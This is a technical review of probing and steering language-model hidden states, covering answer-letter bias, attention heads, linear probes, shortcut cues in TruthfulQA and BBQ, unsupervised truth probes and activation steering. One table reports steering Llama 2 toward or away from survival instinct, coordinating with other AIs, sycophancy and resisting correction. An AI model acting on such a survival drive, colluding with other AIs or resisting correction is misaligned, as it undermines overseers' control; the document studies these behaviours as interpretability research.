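
A model can also favour a particular answer letter regardless of the question. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this selection bias and reports it in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1%, but rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

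The model might prefer the letter A itself (token bias) or whatever comes first in the list (position bias). Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these by shuffling the letters and by removing them. For each letter, they calculated the share of questions the model gets right when that letter is correct, and they used the standard deviation of these shares as the measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, shuffling the letters hardly changed the bias (5.5 to 5.1 points), while removing them cut it to 1.0. That points to token bias, but other models kept a good deal of bias without letters, and for two sizes of Llama 2 the bias rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

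Their model of the bias treats the output as a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option's text

Suppose a model assigns probabilities based on content of 45% to Canberra, 35% to Sydney, and 10% each to Melbourne and Perth, and its priors for positions A to D are 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%. Multiplying each city's probability by the prior for its position gives 0.14 for Sydney, at B, and 0.1125 for Canberra, at C. After rescaling, Sydney has 49% and Canberra 39%, so the model outputs B even though Canberra is more probable on content. A knowledge probe can correct this kind of error easily, because each position is correct equally often in its training data.

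Selection bias probably accounts for only part of the gap that Park and colleagues measured, because they chose prompt formats that gave an even spread of answers. A model can still have preferences that vary from question to question and even out over a whole benchmark. However, Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences are moderately similar across subjects, so they are unlikely to explain a gap that is large on one benchmark and absent on another.

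### Attention heads that do better than the output

Each attention step uses several heads in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token up to it. The head copies more information from tokens whose keys have a larger inner product with the query.

Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the answer letter to a few such heads. In most of the layers they examined in Olmo 7B Instruct, one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the letters' scores. The feed-forward steps mainly raised the scores of all four letters together, without favouring the right one. They analysed only questions the models answered correctly, so their results don't show whether these heads fail when a model answers wrongly. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL, which also processes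 images, the attention of four such "copy" heads varies with the symbols used for the options.

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, used single heads to answer the questions. Their score for option i is

S_i = qᵀk_i

where q is the head's query at the last token and k_i is its key at the line break after option i. They leave out the adjustment that models normally make for the distance between tokens. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. No classifier needs training, but they did pick the best head for each dataset using labelled questions, 5% of the total. The table compares the accuracy of the model's output with that of the chosen head, in per cent and without solved examples in the prompt.

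| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 → 62.5 | 80.7 → 84.2 | 39.2 → 64.0 | 51.5 → 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.4 → 64.9 | 87.2 → 90.9 | 68.4 → 71.5 | 55.8 → 64.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.3 → 74.5 | 82.0 → 87.6 | 82.5 → 82.1 | 44.3 → 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 → 75.9 | 88.9 → 91.3 | 69.5 → 85.2 | 18.9 → 68.7 |

The best attention head is usually more accurate than the model's output, though not for Llama 3 70B on MMLU and HellaSwag. Some of the largest gains may have little to do with knowledge. Tulchinskii and colleagues added two options to every question, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. Llama 3.1 70B's output accuracy of 18.9% is close to a random guess among six options, and a model that often picked the extra two would score that badly. Selecting heads on labelled questions favours those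 that avoid both. On HellaSwag, instruction training raised the output accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 29 points and that of the best head by only 7.5, so most of the gap between head and output in the base model seems to come from its trouble with the format. Solved examples in the prompt also closed part of the gap, as did correcting for selection bias, though not reliably across models and datasets.

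When Tulchinskii and colleagues switched off all the heads that scored above chance in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy fell to nearly random. The model therefore depends on these heads as a group, even where its output is less accurate than the best single head. The most reliable heads were in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and the researchers suggest that later layers override them. Switching the heads off can't test this, because it removes their signal before the later layers receive it.

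### Later layers that reverse an earlier answer

The clearest evidence for overriding comes from prompts that contain wrong examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models up to 40 solved classification examples with consistently wrong labels, followed by a new case. To see what a model would answer partway through, they applied its final step to an intermediate hidden state:

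scores at layer l = W_U · LN(h_l)

This technique, called the logit lens, is a stricter test than a probe because it uses the model's own output matrix and has no weights to fit.

Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. It then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers, which for GPT-J were between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all of the 14 datasets. After wrong examples, the full GPT-J model was 37.4% accurate on average, but switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Switching off only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward steps barely changed it (38.0%).

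They then searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and raise the probability of those labels. Removing the five strongest of these "false induction heads" reduced the accuracy difference between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by 38.9% on average. Most of the difference remained, so other parts of the model must contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of heads that help process wrong examples.

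A typical benchmark prompt has no wrong examples to copy, so false induction heads can't explain the gap on TruthfulQA. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping early often helps after correct examples too. But their average for GPT2-XL, the model they give as an example, falls from 54.2% to 53.7% when the late layers are switched off.

Park and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe's accuracy rises through the middle layers and then levels off. If later layers overrode the correct answer by erasing it, accuracy should fall in those layers, but the answer remains recoverable even when the model outputs something else.

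### Two probes and the angle between them

Park and colleagues describe this coexistence geometrically. A probe's scores depend only on the part of the hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the probe's weight vectors. Since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the choice, they subtract the average weight vector from each weight vector before taking the span. With four options, the resulting subspace has at most three dimensions, while the hidden state has roughly 4,000. The knowledge probe defines a knowledge subspace, and the prediction probe defines a prediction subspace.

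Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0°, and their second is 90°. To compute the angles, let the columns of Q_K and Q_P be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the two subspaces. Then

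cos θᵢ = σᵢ(Q_Kᵀ Q_P)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. Park and colleagues report the mean of the angles.

For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and BBH-Algorithmic, the mean angle is about 60° to 80° in the early and middle layers and rises to nearly 90° in the late ones. Random subspaces of the same size have a mean angle of 88.7°, because almost any two directions in such a large space are close to perpendicular.

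The angle ignores which hidden states actually occur. Park and colleagues therefore add a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the two subspaces arrange the same examples. If H has one hidden state per row, let X = HQ_K and Y = HQ_P, with the average over examples subtracted from each column. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Park and colleagues found values of 0.4 to 0.8, against at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

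The two results are compatible because two probes can be at nearly 90° to each other and still give the same scores. Suppose a hidden state has two entries that are always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (0, 1) are at 90°, but they give every example the same score, and their CKA is 1.

### Why the correlation does not show a cause

Park and colleagues tested whether the angle is related to the gap across eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose the layer where the knowledge probe was most accurate and compared the mean angle there with the share of questions on which the probe and the model disagree. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the benchmarks on each measure, was 0.976 for Llama (p = 0.001). With eight benchmarks and no ties, this means the two orders are identical except that two neighbouring benchmarks are swapped. For Qwen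 the correlation was 0.619 (p = 0.106), which could easily be chance with so few benchmarks.

We should expect some correlation between the angle and the gap because of how they are defined. The angle compares the weights of the knowledge probe and the prediction probe, and two probes with similar weights will usually make similar choices on the same hidden states. The gap compares the knowledge probe's choices with the model's, which is nearly the same as comparing the two probes' choices, because the prediction probe matches the model on most questions, often more than 90%.

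The model's errors may also contribute to the angle between the two probes. When the model answers wrongly, for whatever reason, such as a preference for a letter or a popular misconception, the probes' training labels differ, so their fitted weights can differ too. Chance in the fitting can also add to the angle, because each option has several thousand weights and many solutions do about equally well. One could test this by measuring the angle between two knowledge probes trained on separate samples of the same benchmark. If that angle were also close to 90°, the angle between a knowledge probe and a prediction probe would mean little.

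The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the number of options and training examples, and eight data points are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Steering is a more direct test, but even if it succeeded, it would not show what caused the error, because pushing a model toward the correct option can work regardless of why it chose the wrong one.

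## Whether the probe reads the model's knowledge or learns the answers from its labels

Only the knowledge probe was trained on labels that give the correct answers, so when Park and colleagues find that it scores higher than the model, some of the difference may come from those labels rather than from what the model knew.

The probe probably didn't memorise the test answers. Park and colleagues' training, validation and test sets all contain a multiple of eight prompts for questions with four options, and a multiple of six for questions with three. This suggests that they split the data by question and kept all the orderings of a question's options in the same set, so the probe wasn't tested on questions it had trained on. The labels can still teach it a pattern that holds across questions, for example that the correct answer is usually the one that denies something.

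The probe gains most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, and both have regularities of this kind. On the MMLU science subjects, it gained almost nothing, even with more than 10,000 labelled prompts. This pattern fits the objection, but it also fits the view that models know more than their output shows on TruthfulQA and BBQ, because the creators of both benchmarks wrote the questions to elicit wrong answers from people or models.

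### BBQ and the option "undetermined"

A BBQ question describes two people, for instance a young and an old job applicant, and asks which of them is bad with computers. In half of the questions, the passage leaves this open and the correct answer is "undetermined". In the other half, an added sentence settles it. According to the conference version of the paper, Llama 3.1 8B chose "undetermined" on only 13–27% of the questions, while the probes chose it on 38–51%.

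If "undetermined" is the correct answer to 50% of the questions and a model chooses it on only 13%, the model gets at least 37% of all questions wrong, so its accuracy can't be above 63%. Llama scored 59.9% on the age questions and 67.6% on the religion questions, so the 13% must be its rate on the age questions. At least 37 of its 40 percentage points of error there come from naming a person when it should have abstained.

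Knowing the base rate would not be enough to correct these errors. If Llama switched to "undetermined" on another 37% of the age questions, picked at random from those where it had named a person, it would gain about 16 points and lose about 20, even if all its existing "undetermined" answers were correct. The probe gained 29.3 points, so it must be able to distinguish passages that settle the answer from those that don't.

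That isn't necessarily unused knowledge. Llama may already give "undetermined" a higher score on open passages than on settled ones, but not high enough for it to become its answer. The added sentence also makes settled passages longer, so a classifier could tell the two kinds apart by length alone. Parrish, Chen and colleagues built BBQ in 2022 by filling a limited set of handwritten templates with different people and details, so splitting the data by question can still leave near-copies of the test questions in the training set.

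A k-way probe can't learn a preference for "undetermined" through its constant terms, because that option appears in each position equally often. It can learn the preference only if the hidden state linearly encodes the position of "undetermined". The same applies to any shortcut based on an option's wording.

### TruthfulQA and the wording of true answers

The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The tree eliminates options that mean the same thing, because only one option can be correct. For example, if one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, the tree eliminates both. It also picks the option that differs most from the rest. When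 Turner had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro make these judgements, the tree reached about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

The knowledge probes scored 76.3% with Llama and 80.1% with Qwen2.5 7B, close to the theoretical figure. The comparison is rough because Park and colleagues kept three wrong options per question, which removed some of the paraphrases that give the answer away.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a response from the benchmark's creators, offers one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models did better on this version than on the old one. The paper argues that capable models should have done better with more options if they had been using the extra options to narrow down the answer. This is weak evidence, since guessing is right half the time with two options and much less often with five or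 six. The models also hadn't trained on the benchmark's answer key, so their results can't rule out this shortcut in a probe that had.

The new version still has a shortcut. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that receives six features of an answer's text and never sees the question:

- whether the answer opens with a negation;
- how many negations it contains;
- how much it hedges;
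- its number of words;
- the average length of its tokens;
- the variety of its vocabulary.

The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false, where chance is 50%. The strongest cue was negation, which opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. *Judging by the Cover* used a penalised logistic regression with grouped cross-validation, which is similar to how a linear probe is fitted. Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions from popular benchmarks can often be answered from the options alone.

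A classifier trained on TruthfulQA can learn these cues from the wording of true answers even when it has access to a language model's representations. *Judging by the Cover* tested this with questions in which the false answer has the features typical of a true one. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right on 26.7% of these questions, well below chance. After training on 476 question pairs selected to remove the cues, it reached 45.0%. Out of nine types of classifier tested, four others also improved significantly.

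Park and colleagues' probes may have learned the same thing, but no one has tested them on the cleaned questions, and their format differs from the two-option version. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They computed and evaluated their truthfulness directions on TruthfulQA, so they can't separate what the labels contributed from the advantage of matching the test data.

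### Controls that could separate the explanations

Five controls would help to show where the probe's advantage comes from.

| Control | Result that supports the objection | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the probe on arbitrary labels | The probe learns them about as well as the correct answers | The probe learns them much less well |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | It matches the probe | It falls well short of the probe |
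| Use the labels to recalibrate the model's option scores | The recalibrated scores match the probe | They stay close to the model's original accuracy |
| Train the probe on a model with random weights | It does almost as well as on the trained model | It does little better than guessing |
| Apply the probe to a new dataset | Its advantage disappears | It still beats the model |

Hewitt and Liang introduced the first control in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were studying probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe could succeed only by memorising words, because the labels had no relation to anything the network had learned. They defined

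selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second layer but much less selective. The layer with the most accurate probe is therefore not always the one that best represents the property.

Their control can't be copied directly to multiple-choice questions, because it relies on words from the training set turning up again in the test set, and questions shouldn't be repeated that way. If each question had its own random label, the probe would score about 25% on new questions no matter how much it had memorised. A better control would use an arbitrary rule that also applies to new questions, such as assigning a random number to every word and treating the option whose first word has the highest number as correct. The model is unlikely to compute this answer,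 so a probe that learned the rule well would show how much it can pick up from wording.

A text-only classifier tests for shortcuts more directly. If it scored 65% on TruthfulQA and the probe scored 80%, the hidden states would be adding something, but some of the probe's 80% could still come from shortcuts. The probe's accuracy on the questions the text-only classifier gets wrong would show how well it does without them.

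Recalibration tests whether the information was already in the model's output. For BBQ, one could fit

s′ᵢ = sᵢ + c uᵢ

where sᵢ is the model's logit for option i, uᵢ is 1 for "undetermined" and 0 for the other options, and c is a single number fitted on the training labels. Suppose the model gives "undetermined" 40% on an open passage and one of the people 45%, while on a settled passage it gives "undetermined" 5% and the right person 80%. Setting c to log 2 doubles the weight of "undetermined" before rescaling. That corrects the first answer and leaves the second unchanged. If this adjustment brought Llama close to the probe's 89.1% on the age questions, most of the gap would be a badly placed threshold, and the explanation would not need knowledge that is missing from the output.

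Probing an untrained model would show how much a probe can do with the prompt alone, passed through random layers. This check is worth running because random layers improved a classifier in Alain and Bengio's digit experiment. But a poor result on the untrained model wouldn't prove that the probe reads knowledge from the trained one, because training also teaches a model to represent negation and hedging, the cues that give away answers on TruthfulQA.

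Park and colleagues report only one of the five controls, transfer to new datasets. They use random baselines for the angles between subspaces, but not for the accuracy of the probes. Their other checks vary the wrong options and the amount of training data.

Ye and colleagues also tested the linear probe on questions about events after OLMo 2's release. A probe that only picked up regularities in the text should do about as well on these as on facts from the training data. For the 7B model, the probe gave correct answers an average score of 80–83% on facts from the training data and 61–64% on the later events. For the 32B model, the averages were 71–78% and about 51%. This suggests that exposure to a fact matters, but the two groups of questions also came from different sources, and the questions about later events include only ones that the models had failed. The scores were also unstable.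 Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the 32B model's score on one set of later events from 51% to 70%, although the examples can't have given the model the missing facts.

### Transfer to other datasets

A probe that reads the model's general sense of which answer is correct should work on questions it wasn't trained on. Park and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They used probes from one dataset to steer the model on another and measured how much this raised the agreement between the model and the knowledge probe. Transfer was weak in most cases, and in some the steering reduced agreement.

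They highlight two exceptions. Probes trained on BBH-NLP, a set of language tasks, raised agreement by 4.81 points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and probes trained on TruthfulQA raised it by 5.72 points on BBQ-Age. Probes used on the same dataset they were trained on raised agreement by 12 to 22 points, depending on the dataset and the number of layers changed.

TruthfulQA and BBQ use different symbols and numbers of options, so the probe can't have transferred from TruthfulQA to BBQ by favouring particular symbols. But true answers on TruthfulQA tend to be negative or hedged, and BBQ's "undetermined" answer is hedged too. A probe that had learned to prefer such answers would also transfer.

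Within the BBH sets, transfer depended more on the type of reasoning than on the benchmark. Probes from GSM8K or the logic puzzles helped on BBH-NLP mainly with date problems and reasoning about coloured objects. They did more harm than good on film recommendations and on a task about humorous changes to names. This pattern is harder to explain by the wording of the options, since logic puzzles and date problems share little wording. The pattern suggests that the probes picked up some features of how the model handles related tasks.

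These results are inconclusive, partly because a small gain could mean either that the probe selects answers poorly on the new dataset or that it selects them well but the intervention fails to change the output. Comparing the transferred probe's own accuracy with the model's would help distinguish these explanations. Weak transfer also doesn't prove that a probe relies on shortcuts, since a model could represent correct answers to arithmetic and to trivia in different directions.

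### Probes trained without labels

One way to keep a probe from learning the answers from its labels is to train it without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", they make one text that ends in "yes", x⁺, and another that ends in "no", x⁻. They run the model on both and subtract the average hidden state of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which of the two words it was given. A linear probe with a logistic function then assigns each text a probability p of being true, and the training minimises the average of

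L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every question. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Swapping true and false leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so the method separates answers into two groups without determining which group is true. When measuring accuracy, Burns and colleagues counted as true whichever group gave the higher score. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers to prompts without solved examples. This gain can't come from fitting an answer key, but it is much smaller than the supervised probes' gain on TruthfulQA.

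However, truth isn't the only property that produces a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in 2023, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any feature f that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, for instance whether the question mentions a city. Let

p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f

The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. A linear probe can't represent every such feature, so the proof doesn't show which one the probe will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. When they added one of two random words to each film review, CCS tended to separate the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could end up predicting her opinion.

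Levinstein and Herrmann raised a related objection in 2023, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and the supervised classifier from Azaria and Mitchell, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to negated ones. They also argued that a probe could succeed on a dataset without having found what the model believes. It might have found another property that a statement has and its negation lacks, such as being widely accepted. A probe for widely accepted statements would do nearly as well as a probe for true ones on many topics, but it would fail on TruthfulQA, which consists of popular misconceptions.

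A probe trained without labels can't learn the answers from them, but it may still find a property that merely correlates with truth. Labels rule out some of these properties, but not those that correlate with truth throughout the training data.

### Recall and truth

One such property may be whether the model is recalling something at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect this and carry much less information about whether the output is true. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences built from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that continues with "Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. It has no such association when it names a city for someone it knows nothing about.

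Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the tokens of the person or thing in question and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, with 1,000 examples per class. With the last token's hidden state as input, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors but 0.69 for associated ones in Llama, and 0.92 and 0.63 in Mistral. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse also worked less well on associated errors. It refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that kind, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on associated ones.

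Part of this contrast follows from how the errors were sorted. Unassociated errors differ from correct answers by definition, since the model relies less on the subject. Associated errors resemble correct answers in this respect, which makes them harder to detect. Even the 0.69 isn't clear evidence of a signal for truth. In every associated error, the model relies on the subject more than its average for correct answers, so a probe that only measured this reliance could partly separate the two groups.

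Still, the result makes the high accuracy on TruthfulQA harder to explain. A popular misconception is a typical associated error, like answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. If hidden states contain little information about whether such answers are true, a probe should do badly on TruthfulQA, yet Park and colleagues' probes gain the most there. The shortcuts in the benchmark would explain the difference. The format might explain it too, because a multiple-choice prompt puts the correct answer next to the misconception, while Cheang and colleagues probed a single completion. A text-only baseline on Park and colleagues' questions would help decide between these explanations.

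### Information present and information used

Defenders of the probes can reply that a linear probe computes only weighted sums of the hidden state and has never seen the test questions, so if it picks the right option, the hidden state must contain information about which option is right. Park and colleagues' results support this reply. They retrained the probes on as little as 10% of the examples, about 220 prompts for TruthfulQA, and steering with these probes still improved on the original model in every setting they tested. The probe also scores about 10 points higher on Qwen3 32B than on Qwen3 4B with the same questions and labels, so the model must contribute something beyond the labels.

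The reply is correct but incomplete, because a shortcut is also information in the hidden state. The six-feature classifier for TruthfulQA has only seven parameters, so a few hundred examples are plenty to fit it. Success with little data makes it unlikely that the probe memorised a complicated rule, but it doesn't rule out a simple one. A larger model may also represent the wording of the options more clearly.

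Information about the correct option in a hidden state can be present, accessible or used. It is present if some classifier, however complex, could predict that option from the hidden state better than chance. This is a weak condition, since a powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself. The information is accessible if a simple rule, such as a weighted sum fitted to a modest number of examples, can extract it. It is used if the model's answer depends on it.

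The probe results show that someone with labelled examples can access information about the correct option, but not that the model could have found it without those examples. In BBQ, for instance, the hidden state may distinguish passages that leave the question open from those that settle it, while the prompt doesn't specify how often the model should abstain. The model's wrong answers would then reflect a lack of guidance about the task more than a failure to express knowledge.

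Probe accuracy also can't show whether the model uses the information, but steering can test this. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a direction can predict the correct answer because it correlates with something the model relies on, without being the direction that changes the model's output most effectively.

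## Steering along one fixed direction

The simplest way to test whether a model uses a direction is to add the same vector to its hidden states on every prompt, using the earlier formula h′ = h + a v, and see whether its answers change. Most of the work is choosing the direction v, the strength a, and where to add the vector.

### The steps of an intervention

1. Obtain v, usually a probe direction or a mean difference, from labelled examples.
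2. Choose the layer. Researchers typically try many layers and keep the one with the largest effect.
3. Choose the tokens. If the model outputs only a letter, changing the last token of the prompt can be enough. If it writes a longer answer, researchers usually repeat the addition at every token it generates.
4. Set the strength. Models differ enormously in the length of their hidden states. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, it is about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A push of length one is a tenth of Llama's hidden state and a negligible part of Gemma's, so they set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length.
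5. Run the model on held-out questions and measure the target effect, for instance the change in accuracy or in the probability of the correct option.
6. Measure the side effects, for instance how much the model's predictions on unrelated text change. Any large enough push will disturb the output, so a random direction makes a useful control.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to close the gap between probe and output in this way. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. They made 5,918 question-answer pairs from the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false. They then trained a separate linear probe for each attention head, using that head's output at the last token of each pair.

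Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best one, on a head in the 14th layer, was right on 83.3% of the validation pairs. About 56% of the answers in the dataset are false, so a probe that always predicted "false" would be right on about 56% of them.

Li and colleagues ranked the heads by the accuracy of their probes and changed only the top K. For each of these heads, they replaced the output z with

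z′ = z + α σ θ

where θ is a direction of length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is a strength shared by all the heads. A head whose output varies a lot along θ therefore gets a larger push. The model multiplies each head's output by a fixed matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Because that multiplication is linear, the shifts in a layer add up to one fixed vector in the residual stream, the same for every question.

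In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. But the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model can score higher by declining to answer. Li and colleagues' main metric therefore multiplies the scores for truthfulness and informativeness. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which users can adjust by changing α.

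"Inference-Time Intervention" also reports a 40-point difference between the probe's accuracy and that of LLaMA's written answers. The two figures are hard to compare because a probe guessing between "true" and "false" is right about half the time, and written answers have no such baseline. Another difficulty is that the heads and directions came from TruthfulQA's own answers, whose wording partly gives away which ones are true. The intervention did help on three other benchmarks, though by less.

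Li and colleagues compared three choices for θ: the probe direction, the mean difference, and a direction found by CCS, which trains a probe without labels. Moving along the probe direction is the quickest way to raise the probe's score, but Li and colleagues found that the mean difference can steer better, as Sadeghi and Becker note.

### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied the mean difference directly to the residual stream. They wrote two prompts for each of several hundred two-option questions. One prompt ended with the letter of the answer that showed a certain behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other ended with the other letter. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states at those letters:

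v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(questionᵢ, letter with the behaviour) − h(questionᵢ, other letter)]

The two prompts are identical up to the last token, so subtracting their hidden states removes much of what is specific to the question. The hidden states also differ by whether the letter is A or B. This difference cancels in the average only if the answer showing the behaviour is A as often as B.

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layers 14 and 15 of the 13B version. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. The table shows the average probability, over 50 test questions, that the 13B model gave to the answer showing the behaviour when they subtracted the vector at layer 13, left the model unchanged, or added the vector.

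| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Accepting correction | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 44% | 49% | 66% |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Refusal | 56% | 78% | 86% |

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven probabilities, and adding it raised all but sycophancy, which fell slightly in both cases. These figures may somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers also used held-out test questions to look for the best layer. GPT-4 and human readers both rated the model's free-form text worse at larger multipliers. At the strengths the researchers chose, the vectors had little effect on 570 MMLU questions that they had reduced to two options each.

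Park and colleagues compared their method, KAPPA, with a contrastive activation addition baseline on six benchmarks with a large knowledge-prediction gap. KAPPA, which adjusts each hidden state separately, made the model's choice agree with the probe's more often than the baseline did.

A fixed vector is the same for every question, which is a handicap when the correct letter varies. Adding the knowledge probe's weight vector for option C raises the probe's score for C on every question, including those where B is correct. A direction that favours no letter avoids this problem, but it can help only if the later layers combine it with information about the current question's options. It would have to act as something like an instruction to prefer the true option, and the later layers would have to determine which option that is.

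### Why the best probe may not be the best push

A small example shows how the probe direction and the mean difference can come apart. Suppose hidden states have two entries and fall into two classes, correct and incorrect. The first entry is on average 1 higher in the correct class, and the second has the same average in both, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9:

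Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If both classes follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the linear probe that separates them best is the linear discriminant

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

The inverse of Σ is [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1] divided by 0.19, so w is proportional to (1, −0.9). To compare this probe with the mean difference, let d′ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the score within a class:

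d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣw)

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the mean difference, d′ is 1 and the AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76. For (1, −0.9), the distance between the averages is still 1, but the variance of the score is 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19. That gives d′ = 1/0.44 = 2.29 and an AUROC of Φ(1.62) = 0.95.

The second entry doesn't distinguish the classes by itself, but it shares most of the first entry's random variation. Subtracting it removes that variation, just as subtracting a recording of background noise can make a voice clearer. A push along w changes the second entry, which is like changing the noise recording and expecting the speaker to talk louder.

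The cosine between w and the mean difference is 1/√1.81 = 0.74. If the later layers respond only to the first entry, a push of length one along w has 74% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference. The push along w also lowers the second entry by 0.67, which doesn't affect the answer but may change something else. The resulting hidden state is unusual because the two entries normally rise and fall together. A push of length one is about three standard deviations along w but only one along the mean difference.

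A push of length one raises the probe's score, wᵀh, by 1.35 along w and by 1 along the mean difference. A researcher who judged the intervention by this score would therefore prefer w, even though it changes the answer less.

This depends on how the later layers use the hidden state. If they weighted the two entries as the probe does, the probe direction would be the better push. The example shows that the best probe and the best push can differ, but an experiment is needed to tell whether they do in a real model.

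### Comparing the directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker ran such an experiment with a family of directions that leads from the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the researchers scale each direction to length one. With a small λ, the correlations between entries strongly influence the direction. As λ grows, they matter less, and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-entry example, the family looks like this:

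| λ | Direction before scaling | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

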